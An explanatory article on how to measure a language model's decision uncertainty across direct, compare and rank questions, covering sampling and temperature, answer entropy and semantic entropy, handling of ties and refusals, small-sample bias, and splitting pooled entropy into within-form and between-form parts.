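# Measuring a language model's decision uncertainty across direct, compare and rank questions

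## What are direct, compare and rank questions, and what is decision uncertainty?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now score job applications, grade texts and answer questions about what a person ought to do. A user can ask a model for such a decision in several ways. A *direct question* presents a single option and asks for a yes or no, a score or a short verdict. A *compare question* presents two options and asks which is preferable. A *rank question* presents three or more options and asks the model to put them in order. The *question format* is the type of question asked.

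Suppose a small foundation can fund one of four projects: (A) a mobile dental clinic, (B) a reading programme in a prison, (C) flood sensors for a river valley, or (D) repairs to a village hall. In a direct question, the grants officer gives a model application A alone and asks for a score from 1 to 5. In a compare question, she gives it A and B and asks which to fund. In a rank question, she gives it all four and asks for an order. The text of the applications stays the same. The model's *decision uncertainty* is how much its answer varies when she repeats the same question many times. For example, the model may choose A over B almost every time but give A scores ranging from 3 to 5.

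Some of that difference would appear even with a flawless judge, because the formats are slightly different questions. A judge can be sure that A and B both deserve a 4 but have no idea which is better, or doubt that either deserves money but be certain that A is better than B. The formats also allow different numbers of answers, so their raw spreads are not on the same scale. A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, a score from 1 to 5 has five, and a ranking of four applications has 24, or 75 if ties are allowed.

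### From a prompt to an answer

Software splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks, and a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the example of a question about the capital of Scotland. The same prompt may produce a full sentence naming Edinburgh, a shorter one, or, by an unlucky pick, "Glasgow". When a prompt demands a one-letter reply, as in "Answer A or B", the whole decision can depend on a single pick, with probabilities of, for example, 0.7 for "A" and 0.3 for "B".

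Picking at random in proportion to these probabilities is called *sampling*. *Temperature* is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the pick. If the model gives token *i* a raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the split between A and B is 0.70 to 0.30 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it becomes 0.84 to 0.16, and at temperature 2 it becomes 0.60 to 0.40. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which is A. The grants officer could therefore see about 60, 70, 84 or 100 votes for A in a hundred tries with the same model and prompt, so a reported spread means little without the temperature used. Herbold and Lemmerich conclude that choosing a temperature in effect means choosing a different language model.

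Scores work the same way. Suppose the model gives application A a 3 with probability 0.40, a 4 with probability 0.35 and a 5 with probability 0.25. The most probable score is 3 but the average is 3.85, and an officer who sees only the printed "3" cannot tell that a 4 was almost as likely. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested both ways of reading the distribution when models grade texts. The average was more accurate than the most probable answer in 92 of 120 comparisons with human preferences.

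### Why repeated answers differ

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, most obviously because of sampling. On ordinary servers, its answers can still vary at temperature 0, which should remove that randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes an experiment that ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on an open Qwen model and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

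The texts differed because computers round as they add, which means that adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many other people's requests the server is handling, which users can't see or control. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

For a one-letter answer, this should matter only when the options are nearly tied. But many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and a small divergence early in a long text can grow as the text continues. Some models don't let the user turn this reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, reasoning is always on in that model, so each time the officer repeats her question, the model writes new reasoning before it answers.

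Reasoning also changes what a probability measures. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of scores with and without a brief explanation before the score. When GPT-4o scored one text at a time on a standard set of graded responses, the standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. They attribute the drop to the model committing to one line of reasoning, which removes the earlier spread. The model wrote only its most probable explanation, so the smaller figure describes the spread of scores *given that explanation*. A different explanation might have led to a different score with just as narrow a spread. Detecting this requires repeating the whole run, including the reasoning.

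Researchers also have less control over sampling than they used to. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to documentation from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The later Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature but the default, according to LiteLLM, which makes similar software. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, requested a temperature of 0.7 but had to run the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families at the provider's default. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) had two Claude models rate occupational tasks through an interface with no temperature setting, so it calls its ratings "not deterministic by construction". Differences in decision uncertainty between two companies' models may therefore partly reflect the companies' default settings.

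### What decision uncertainty is

Decision uncertainty is the spread of a model's choices over the options of one decision. If the officer asks "A or B?" ten times and gets A every time, she has observed no spread. Five of each would be the largest possible spread for two options. Before counting, she must decide which replies mean the same choice. For example, "A", "Application A" and "Fund the dental clinic" all mean A.

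In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) defined the *action likelihood* as the total probability of all the replies that express a choice of one action. Several of the companies whose models they surveyed did not reveal token probabilities, so they estimated it by asking each version of a question five or ten times at temperature 1 and counting the answers. With so few samples, the estimate is rough. If a model's true probability of choosing A is 0.7, about 92% of sets of ten samples will contain between five and nine A's. They then summarised the spread of answers as entropy, which is 0 when the answer never varies.

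Decision uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a fact. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) works with questions that have correct answers, and its prompt defines uncertainty as "the probability that your answer would be wrong". That definition doesn't apply to the foundation's choice between a dental clinic and a prison reading programme, because that choice has no answer key. Even when a question has a correct answer, the spread of a model's answers may not match its error rate. If a model is asked for Scotland's capital a hundred times and answers "Glasgow" every time, its answers have no spread but are all wrong.

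Statisticians often divide uncertainty into *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from irreducible chance. A 70–30 split between A and B could come from either, and we can't tell which from the count of A's and B's. The applications may leave out something that would settle the matter, or they may be well matched. Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction for a similar reason: the boundary is often unclear, and the published methods compute both kinds in the same way.

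A narrow spread can also come from a weak preference if the question gives the model no way to express one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" as well as naming an option. When it asked the models to state their preferences, these neutral replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of answers, depending on the model. If a question accepts only "A" or "B", a model that would have given a neutral reply has to pick an option instead.

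Decision uncertainty describes how a model's probability is spread over the possible answers, not hesitation as a person feels it. A model with a 70–30 split between A and B prints just "A" or "B" on each run, and the split is visible only in the probabilities or across many runs. Researchers do use the everyday word "confidence" for a narrow distribution. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), for instance, treats low entropy as high confidence.

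### What can change while the options stay the same

Within a single format, an experimenter can still vary the *wording* ("Which should we fund?" or "If you had to choose, which would it be?"), the *option order* (printing B above A) and the *answer labels* (asking the model to reply "1" or "2" instead of "A" or "B"). A *question form* is one exact version of a question, with format, wording, option order and labels all fixed.

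The number of question forms grows quickly. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses 50 wordings to ask a model which of two numbers, names or cities it prefers. With 50 wordings of her question, two orders and two sets of labels, the officer would have 200 forms of the choice between A and B without changing either application. A rank question over four applications has 24 listing orders in a single wording. Most studies vary only some of the wording, order and labels. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) shows each pair of wrongful acts in both orders, which it describes as standard practice, and asks for the number of the worse act.

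It is hard to change a question's format without changing anything else. When the officer moves from "Score A from 1 to 5" to "A or B?", she also changes the wording and the labels, and introduces an option order. If the model's uncertainty then drops, any of these changes could be responsible. Herbold and Lemmerich ask analysts to state which parts of the process they hold fixed and which they vary. Without that statement, a reader cannot tell what might have caused a difference between formats.

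The names can also be confusing, because each line of research uses its own. Research on grading uses *pointwise*, *pairwise* and *listwise* for judgments of one, two or many texts at a time. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tests for demographic bias in hiring, lending and medical triage, calls its formats Rate, Decide and Rank.

| Study | Direct question | Compare question | Rank question |
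|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, grading of texts | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise scoring; pairwise ranking | Listwise |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, bias audit | Rate (score from 1 to 5); Decide (yes or no) | None | Rank (order of four, ties allowed) |
| Scherrer and colleagues, moral survey | None | A/B; Repeat; Compare | None |

"Pairwise ranking" is a compare question despite its name, since the model only says which of two texts it prefers. "Pairwise scoring" is a hybrid because the model sees both texts in one prompt but gives each its own score. The moral survey's templates all show the model both actions. Its "Compare" template is easy to mistake for a direct question because it asks whether the model prefers the first action over the second and accepts only yes or no. The A/B template asks for a letter, and the Repeat template asks the model to copy out the action it would take.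 The templates therefore differ only in wording and labels, so comparing their results cannot show how a model judges an action alone.

### What people do with the numbers

Measures of decision uncertainty can be used to describe a model's values. Scherrer and colleagues say a model has a strong preference for an action when its probability of choosing that action, averaged over question forms, is at least 75%, so anything that changes this probability can change the description. The measures can also be used to keep only firm decisions. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* found Gemma 3 27B completely certain on about 90% of questions, but Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B on only 20% to 30%. A filter that kept only unanimous answers would keep most of Gemma's answers and discard most of the other two models' answers, regardless of which model's judgments were better.

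A system can also use these numbers to decide when to consult a person. *CLAIM* (2026) sends a user's query to several models and measures how much their answers differ, to help decide whether to ask the user what they meant. This measures the spread between models, not the spread of one model's repeated answers. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that automated screening systems pass a model's decisions along without anyone reading every case. Companies now sell models for this purpose, and *Probable but Not Valid* tested fourteen "decision models" from eleven providers. Suppose the foundation automates its first round and sends the officer only those cases where the model's split is closer than 80–20. When asked to choose between A and B, the model picks A nine times in ten, so the case goes through without her review. But when asked whether to fund A, it says yes only six times in ten, so the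 application goes to her.

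## How is uncertainty calculated from a model's answers?

To calculate decision uncertainty, a researcher estimates the probability of each answer and then summarizes those probabilities in one number. The *answer distribution* gives the probability of every possible answer to one form of the question. If the model would choose A 80% of the time when the grants officer asks "A or B?", the answer distribution is 80% A and 20% B. Researchers usually measure the spread of this distribution by its *answer entropy*, in bits.

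### Estimating the answer distribution

The officer can send the same question form *M* times, each in a fresh conversation, and map every reply to an option. The estimated probability of A is the number of replies that choose A divided by *M*, so eight A's in ten replies give 0.8. Scherrer and colleagues mapped the replies with a fixed set of matching rules, but they note that a clustering method or a second language model could do it instead.

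If the provider reveals token probabilities, a single run may be enough. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) describes the calculation. The provider returns the natural logarithm of each token's probability, and raising *e* to that power gives the probability. For example, a log-probability of −0.22 corresponds to a probability of about 0.80. Confidence calculated this way is called *token confidence*. Suppose the model's next token is "A" with probability 0.70, "a" with 0.06, "B" with 0.19 and something else with 0.05. "A" and "a" mean the same choice, so A gets 0.76. The valid answers total 0.95, and dividing by that total gives 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B.

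The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give an answer probability of 0.77. A model that has to copy out "Fund the dental clinic" can therefore look less certain than one that replies "A". *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) describes a common remedy, *perplexity*, which averages over the tokens instead of multiplying their probabilities.

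Uncertainty is even harder to calculate for rankings, because the provider reports probabilities only along the sequence the model printed. If the model printed A, C, B, D, the officer can see how probable C was in second place after A. She can't see what would have followed if B had come first, so she can't work out the probabilities of all 24 orders from one run.

Providers also limit how many alternative tokens they return. Toney-Wails and Wails could get only the 20 most probable tokens at each step from OpenAI and DeepSeek, so they put the remaining probability into a single "other" token. This makes the entropy too low, though usually only slightly. In *Uncertainty Under the Curve*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the top 20 tokens held 99.87% of the probability on average in a model that writes out its reasoning. They calculated that the resulting error was at most 0.031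 bits on average and at most 0.56 bits at the 99th percentile.

Many current models don't reveal token probabilities. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1.

### Entropy and two simpler measures

For answers with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is

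$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The quantity $-\log_2 p$ measures how surprising an answer with probability $p$ is. It is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and 2.32 bits when $p$ is 0.2. Entropy is the average surprise, with each answer weighted by how often it occurs. For an 80–20 split that is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. A 50–50 split has 1 bit and a 95–5 split has 0.29. Entropy falls unevenly as the split widens, by less than 0.3 bits from 50–50 to 80–20 and by more than 0.4 from 80–20 to 95–5.

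Some papers use natural logarithms, which give entropy in *nats*. An even split between two answers is then 0.69, so a reported entropy of 0.7 could mean an 80–20 split in bits or an even split in nats. Scherrer and colleagues evidently use bits, because they equate 0.7 with an 80–20 split. They interpret an average of 0.7 the same way for a group of seven models answering morally ambiguous questions. This is less reliable, because a model that split evenly in 70% of scenarios and never varied in the other 30% would also average 0.7.

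Two simpler measures are the *top-answer probability*, the most common answer's share of all answers, and the *margin*, that share minus the second most common answer's share.

| Answer distribution | Entropy (bits) | Top-answer probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80–20 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 95–5 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50–50–0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50–25–25 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

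With two options, the three measures always agree about which of two distributions is more uncertain. With three or more, they can disagree, as the last two rows show. 50–25–25 is more uncertain than the other distribution by entropy and less uncertain by margin, and the two are tied by top-answer probability. The margin is more useful to an officer who wants to know whether the winner could easily have lost, and entropy is more useful if she wants to know how widely the answers scatter.

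### Grouping replies by meaning

Suppose the officer asks "Which project should we fund?" and lets the model reply freely. Ten replies might be four of "Application A", three of "The dental clinic", one of "A, the mobile clinic" and two of "The prison reading programme". If she treats each wording as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.85 bits. But the first three wordings all refer to Application A, so eight of the ten replies choose the same project. Grouping the replies by project gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

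The second figure is a *semantic entropy*, which measures the spread over meanings instead of wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect arbitrary false answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure in three steps:

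1. Sample several replies to the same question.
2. Put two replies in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

The original version of semantic entropy weights each reply by its token probabilities. A simpler version, *discrete semantic entropy*, counts the replies in each group, so it also works when the provider doesn't share the probabilities. In an A-or-B question, the groups are known in advance, so Scherrer and colleagues' entropy over actions is a form of semantic entropy.

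Grouping removes differences of wording, but it doesn't merge different answers that are equally good. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, give the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. A model that can name many desert animals may spread its probability across them and have high entropy, although any of those answers would be right. Because entropy measures the spread of the replies, it can also be low when the outcome itself is uncertain. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to flip a coin, both replied "heads" in all ten runs. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, but the models' replies had almost none.

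### Replies that choose nothing

Some replies don't choose any option. The model may refuse, recommend funding both projects or give an answer that the matching rules can't parse. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models to choose among 300 airports. They repaired malformed names where they could and discarded the rest.

Scherrer and colleagues left invalid replies out of the count. If a model gave no valid reply to one version of a question, they assigned each action a probability of 0.5. Together, these rules can produce very different results from nearly identical behaviour. Suppose a model refuses nine times out of ten and chooses A once. A then gets a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. If the model refuses all ten times, each action gets a probability of 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit, its maximum.

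A third option is to count "no choice" as a separate answer. In the token example above, 5% of the probability went to something other than A or B. Leaving out this 5% gives an uncertainty of 0.72 bits, and counting it as a third answer gives 0.97 bits. The lower figure measures uncertainty between A and B when the model chooses one of them, and the higher figure also includes uncertainty about whether it will choose. A reader also needs to know how many replies the researcher discarded, because neither figure shows this.

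Researchers can also try to prevent refusals. Scherrer and colleagues instructed the models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions, and found that this was enough to prevent them. But the added instruction changes the question form, so the entropy then measures the model's uncertainty under the new wording.

### Why raw entropies from different formats don't compare

The largest possible entropy for *K* answers is $\log_2 K$ bits, which a model reaches when it gives every answer the same probability.

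| Question about the four applications | Possible answers | Maximum entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare: A or B | 2 | 1.00 |
| Direct: score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Rank: order of four, no ties | 24 | 4.58 |
| Rank: order of four, ties allowed | 75 | 6.23 |

If the officer measures 0.9 bits for the compare question and 1.5 bits for the rank question, the ranking has the higher entropy but is much further below its maximum. A common way to make them comparable is *normalisation*, which divides each entropy by its maximum so that all formats use a scale from 0 to 1. This gives 0.90 for the compare question and 0.33 for the rank question.

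Normalisation puts the numbers on the same scale, but they still describe different things. Suppose the model gives application A a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The entropy is 0.97 bits. On a five-point scale the normalised value is 0.42. On a ten-point scale it would be 0.29, so the model would look more certain only because the officer had added scores that it never uses.

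The problem is worse with rankings. Suppose the model ranks A above B 80% of the time. If it uses only two orders, ABCD with probability 0.8 and BACD with probability 0.2, the entropy of the ranking is 0.72 bits, or 0.16 after normalisation. If it instead places C and D at random, so that the 80% is spread evenly over the 12 orders with A above B and the 20% evenly over the other 12, the entropy is 4.31 bits, or 0.94 after normalisation. The model's preference between A and B is the same in both cases, and the entropies differ only because of C and D, which aren't part of the compare question.

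### Reducing every format to one event

A better remedy is to use every format to estimate how often the model prefers A to B. Each format then yields one probability, whose entropy is at most 1 bit.

For the compare question, the officer counts how often the model chooses A. She should ask both with A listed first and with B listed first, then average the results, as Wang and colleagues did in their pairwise tests. If the average is 95% for A, the entropy is 0.29 bits.

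For the rank question, she collects many rankings and counts how many place A above B, regardless of where C and D fall. If 80% do, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Wang and colleagues also tried a shortcut that needs only one ranking with token probabilities. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 0.48 for first place and B 0.12, A's share between the two is 0.48/0.60, or 80%. If the model then prints C first, they repeat the calculation for second place, continue until A or B appears, and average the results across places. However, the results after first place depend on which items the model happened to print earlier.

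Direct scores take one more step, because the model never compares the two applications. Suppose it scores them as follows:

| Score | Application A | Application B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 70% |

The model scores A and B in separate conversations, so the two scores are independent and their probabilities multiply:

- A scores higher when A gets 4 and B gets 3: 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.
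- B scores higher when A gets 3 and B gets 4: 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%.
- They tie when both get 4 or both get 3: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%.

If the officer splits the ties evenly, A is preferred 42% + 23% = 65% of the time, and the entropy is 0.93 bits. Wang and colleagues use an equivalent measure, the *probability of superiority*, which subtracts B's wins from A's. Here it is 0.30, on a scale where 0 is an even match and 1 means A always wins.

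For the same two applications, A comes out ahead 65% of the time in the direct scores, 95% in the compare question and 80% in the rankings, with entropies of 0.93, 0.29 and 0.72 bits. The entropies can be compared because they all describe the same event. However, reducing the answers to that event discards the model's answer on whether either project deserves money, which may have been the reason for asking a direct question.

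### How ties change the direct result

In the example, almost half of the score pairs tie, so the direct result depends heavily on what the officer does with them.

| Treatment of ties | A preferred | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tie as a third answer | 42%, with 46% tied | 1.41 (maximum 1.58) |
| Give half to each side | 65% | 0.93 |
| Leave ties out | 78% | 0.76 |
| Compare the average scores, 3.6 and 3.3 | 100% | 0 |

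Splitting the ties makes direct scoring look clearly less certain than ranking (0.93 bits against 0.72), while leaving them out almost removes the difference. Comparing the average scores makes direct scoring look the most certain of the three formats, because an average of 3.6 is always higher than one of 3.3. The choice of method can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the effect of format from the same scores.

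Splitting ties doesn't distinguish a model that consistently rates two options as equal from one that wavers between them. If the model gives both applications a 4 every time, its scores don't vary, but every pair ties. Splitting those ties gives 50–50 and 1 bit of entropy, the same as if the model chose between the applications at random.

Ties are common. When GPT-5 scored responses separately, 67% of pairs received identical scores, according to *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026). A finer scale doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues compared pairs of texts by GPT-4o's most probable scores, 17% of pairs tied on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. For the pairs that tied on the nine-point scale, comparing the averages of the same score distributions identified the better text 72% of the time.

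Another option is to model ties explicitly. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes the half-and-half rule as a common heuristic and prefers the Davidson model, which gives each option a strength and adds a parameter, $\nu$, for how often ties occur. If A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then A's wins, B's wins and ties occur in the proportions

$$a \;:\; b \;:\; \nu\sqrt{ab}$$

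The officer's 42%, 12% and 46% give a strength ratio of 3.5 to 1 and a $\nu$ of about 2.05. With just one pair, this ratio is the same as the 78–22 split she gets by leaving ties out. The model is more useful when she has many options and wants consistent strengths for all of them.

I don't expect any single rule to suit every purpose, so the three raw percentages are more informative than any one entropy. Letting the model answer "equal" in the compare and rank questions would also make the comparison between formats fairer, since otherwise only the direct questions allow ties.

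### What too few samples do

Entropy calculated from a few replies is too low on average. *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings* attributes this to chance fluctuations, which make a distribution look less even than it is. If a model's true split is 50–50, ten replies split evenly only about a quarter of the time, and every other result has a lower entropy.

When a model has *K* possible answers and the officer takes *M* samples, the shortfall is approximately

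$$\frac{K-1}{2M\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With two possible answers, this bias is 0.07 bits for ten samples and 0.14 bits for five. Scherrer and colleagues took ten samples per question form for their ambiguous scenarios but only five for the clear-cut ones. The smaller samples could therefore explain part of the lower entropy in the clear-cut scenarios, although the bias is too small to explain a large gap.

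*Bias in O-Information Estimation* points out that the formula holds only when the samples contain each possible answer many times, so it is unreliable for lopsided splits. If the model's true split is 95–5, about 60% of sets of ten replies contain no B, and the officer then measures an entropy of 0. The standard correction adds back the shortfall using the number of different answers observed, according to *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences*. It adds nothing when only one answer is observed.

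The shortfall is largest for rankings. Ten samples can contain at most ten different orders, so their entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, even if the true entropy is 4.58 bits. A model that ordered the four applications at random would show only about 2.97 bits on average, because some orders would repeat by chance, and it would wrongly appear to have a preference. Reducing each ranking to whether A is above B leaves two possible answers instead of 24, which cuts the shortfall to about 0.07 bits.

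Methods based on repeated answers nevertheless typically use only about ten samples, partly because each one takes time and money, according to *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026). McCabe, Melamed and colleagues measured the effect of using so few samples in five open models on four sets of questions. They took the entropy from 100 samples, weighted by token probabilities, as the true value, and found that entropy calculated by counting answers in ten samples was too low on average. Their correction, which estimates how many kinds of answer the samples missed, reduced the average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and more than halved it on biomedical questions.

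Corrections of this kind estimate the *missing mass*, the total probability of answers that haven't appeared yet. The classic estimate is the share of samples whose answer occurred only once. If four of ten sampled rankings each appear only once, the estimated missing mass is 40%. If all ten are different, the estimate is 100%, which can't be right because those ten rankings must have some probability. McCabe and Huang's method handles such cases better, but they note that no estimator is free of bias in general. In their simulations with more options than samples, the estimators with the least bias tended to vary the most from one set of samples to the next.

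A small sample of answers is better for finding a model's most common answer than for measuring its entropy. Huang and colleagues asked models to state probabilities for the 300 airports and repeated the request 20 times. For flights from Indianapolis, the smallest Llama model's top few destinations stabilised quickly, but it named 29 destinations in a single reply and 100 across all 20.

Besides the bias, the estimate has random error. If the true split is 80–20, about 97% of sets of ten will contain between six and ten A's, so the measured entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 0.97 bits. Ten samples per format are too few to reliably distinguish the 0.29 bits of the officer's compare question from the 0.72 bits of her rankings. Scoring A and B ten times each gives 100 possible pairs of scores, but these help less than 100 independent comparisons would, because they contain only ten independent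 judgments of each application.

### Temperature 0 and models that reason first

Repeated answers at temperature 0 give almost no information about uncertainty, because a model with a 51–49 split and one with a 99–1 split both answer A every time, for an entropy of 0. Token probabilities can still distinguish the two, if the provider reveals them. Above temperature 0, the entropy rises with the temperature. For example, a model that splits 70–30 at temperature 1 has an entropy of 0.62 bits at temperature 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 0.97 at 2. Huang and colleagues could repeat their experiment at temperature 0 because the model stated its confidence in each reply as a list of probabilities.

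Models that reason before answering have the reverse problem, because their answers can vary across runs even when the token probabilities in each run are nearly certain. Suppose the officer runs such a model ten times. In eight runs its reasoning concludes in favour of A, and it then prints "A" with a probability of 0.99. In the other two it concludes in favour of B and prints "B" with the same probability. The entropy of the final token is 0.08 bits in every run, but the entropy of the 80–20 split across runs is 0.72 bits. As with the graded texts earlier, the narrow spread applies only to one line of reasoning, which may already have named the answer. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that models usually end their reasoning by settling on one option, with phrases such as "Thus choose A", and rarely weigh how probable the alternatives are.

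Welch and colleagues tested this explanation in models that answer questions about images. They had a Qwen model write out its reasoning, blanked out every mention of its final answer there, and recalculated the probability of the answer. They then scored how well these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.14 with the reasoning intact and 0.48 with the answer blanked out, close to the 0.50 the model had reached without any reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised the score only to 0.21. Much of the model's apparent confidence had come from repeating an answer it had already written.

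On visual mathematics problems, Welch and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the score for token probabilities from 0.43 to 0.22 but raised the score for agreement among ten runs from 0.35 to 0.68. But on photographs of pets, where reasoning didn't improve the model's accuracy, agreement became less informative too.

Averaging the entropy over all the reasoning tokens doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues ran a reasoning model 64 times on each of 198 science questions and calculated the entropy of its final answers. On some questions, token entropy was low at nearly every step of a run, but the final answer changed between runs. Each of the officer's ten or hundred samples therefore has to be a complete new run, which takes considerably more compute than generating a single letter.

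## How can uncertainty due to the question be separated from uncertainty about the choice?

An even split between applications A and B can have two causes. The model may lack a firm preference and choose A about half the time whichever form of question the grants officer uses. Or it may choose A nearly every time under one form and B nearly every time under another. If she pools the answers from all the forms, the entropy is 1 bit in both cases. She can tell the cases apart by also calculating the entropy of the answers to each form separately.

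### Splitting the pooled entropy

Suppose the officer gives each question form $z$ a weight $w_z$, with the weights adding up to 1. If $p_z(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ under form $z$, the pooled probability of that answer is

$$\bar p(a) = \sum_z w_z\, p_z(a)$$

Entropy is average surprise. Someone who knows only the pooled split is surprised by $-\log_2 \bar p(a)$ when the answer is $a$. Someone who also knows which form the officer used is surprised by $-\log_2 p_z(a)$. The first amount equals the second plus $\log_2\,(p_z(a)/\bar p(a))$, and averaging over all answers and forms gives

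$$H(\bar p) = \sum_z w_z H(p_z) + \sum_z w_z \sum_a p_z(a)\log_2\frac{p_z(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

The first term on the right is the *within-form uncertainty*, the average answer entropy when the form is held fixed. The second is the *between-form uncertainty*, the extra entropy when the officer pools answers to different forms. Statisticians call it the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) explains that it is also the *mutual information* between form and answer, which is the average number of bits the officer learns about the answer from knowing the form.

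The between-form part can't be negative. For each form, the inner sum is the extra surprise from predicting that form's answers with the pooled distribution instead of its own, and wrong probabilities never predict better on average than right ones. The extra surprise is zero only when the two distributions match, so the between-form part is zero only when every form has the same answer distribution. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same decomposition works for any *concave* measure of uncertainty, meaning one that is at least as high for a mixture as for its parts on average.

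A negative result therefore points to a problem with the calculation. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) warns that negative values can appear when researchers estimate the pooled and separate entropies from different sets of model calls. The officer avoids this by calculating both from the same replies, with the same weights.

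She also has to subtract the average entropy over all forms, not the entropy of one original form. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put open survey questions to four models 200 times with a fixed prompt and 200 times with paraphrases drawn from a set of ten. On the question about the most important problem, paraphrasing lowered Llama 3.1 8B's entropy from 4.81 to 4.61 nats. Sampling error aside, this means that the paraphrases had lower entropy on average than the fixed prompt, not that the between-form part was negative.

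### The same total with different causes

| Answer distributions | Pooled entropy (bits) | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 on every form | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90–10 on one form, 10–90 on another | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 65–35 direct, 95–5 compare, 80–20 rank | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

In the first row, knowing the form doesn't help predict the answer. In the second, knowing the form removes more than half of the uncertainty. The third row is the officer's earlier example, in which she reduced all three formats to whether the model prefers A to B. The pooled split is 80–20, and about nine tenths of its entropy remains when she looks at each format separately.

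The between-form figure is only 0.07 bits, even though A's share ranges from 65% to 95%, because all three formats favour A and knowing the format doesn't help much in predicting a single answer. The model still appears much less certain in the direct scores (0.93 bits) than in the compare question (0.29 bits). A low between-form figure shows that the answer distributions are similar, but the officer should still report the entropy of each format.

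The split also depends on what she counts as one form. Her 95% for the compare question averages both listing orders. Suppose the model chooses A 100% of the time when A comes first and 90% when B comes first. Then about 0.05 of the 0.29 bits come from the order, but they appear under "within" in the table because she counts the compare question as one form.

### Consistency and certainty as separate scores

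Scherrer and colleagues report the two parts as separate scores. Their *question-form consistency* is 1 minus the between-form uncertainty, so a model that ignores the form scores 1. Their *average question-form-specific action entropy* is the within-form uncertainty. The model in the table's second row scores 0.47 on both, and the officer's three formats score 0.93 for consistency and 0.65 for entropy. Reading the scores together gives four cases:

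| | Low entropy within forms | High entropy within forms |
|---|---|---|
| **High consistency** | The model makes the same choice in every form | The model is split in much the same way in every form |
| **Low consistency** | The form largely decides the choice | The model is split, and the split changes with the form |

Scherrer and colleagues interpret high entropy within question forms as a sign that the question is ambiguous to the model. They find low consistency combined with low entropy hardest to interpret, because the model appears to hold a definite belief that changes with the form of the question. An officer who tried only one form would see a firm preference and have no reason to doubt it.

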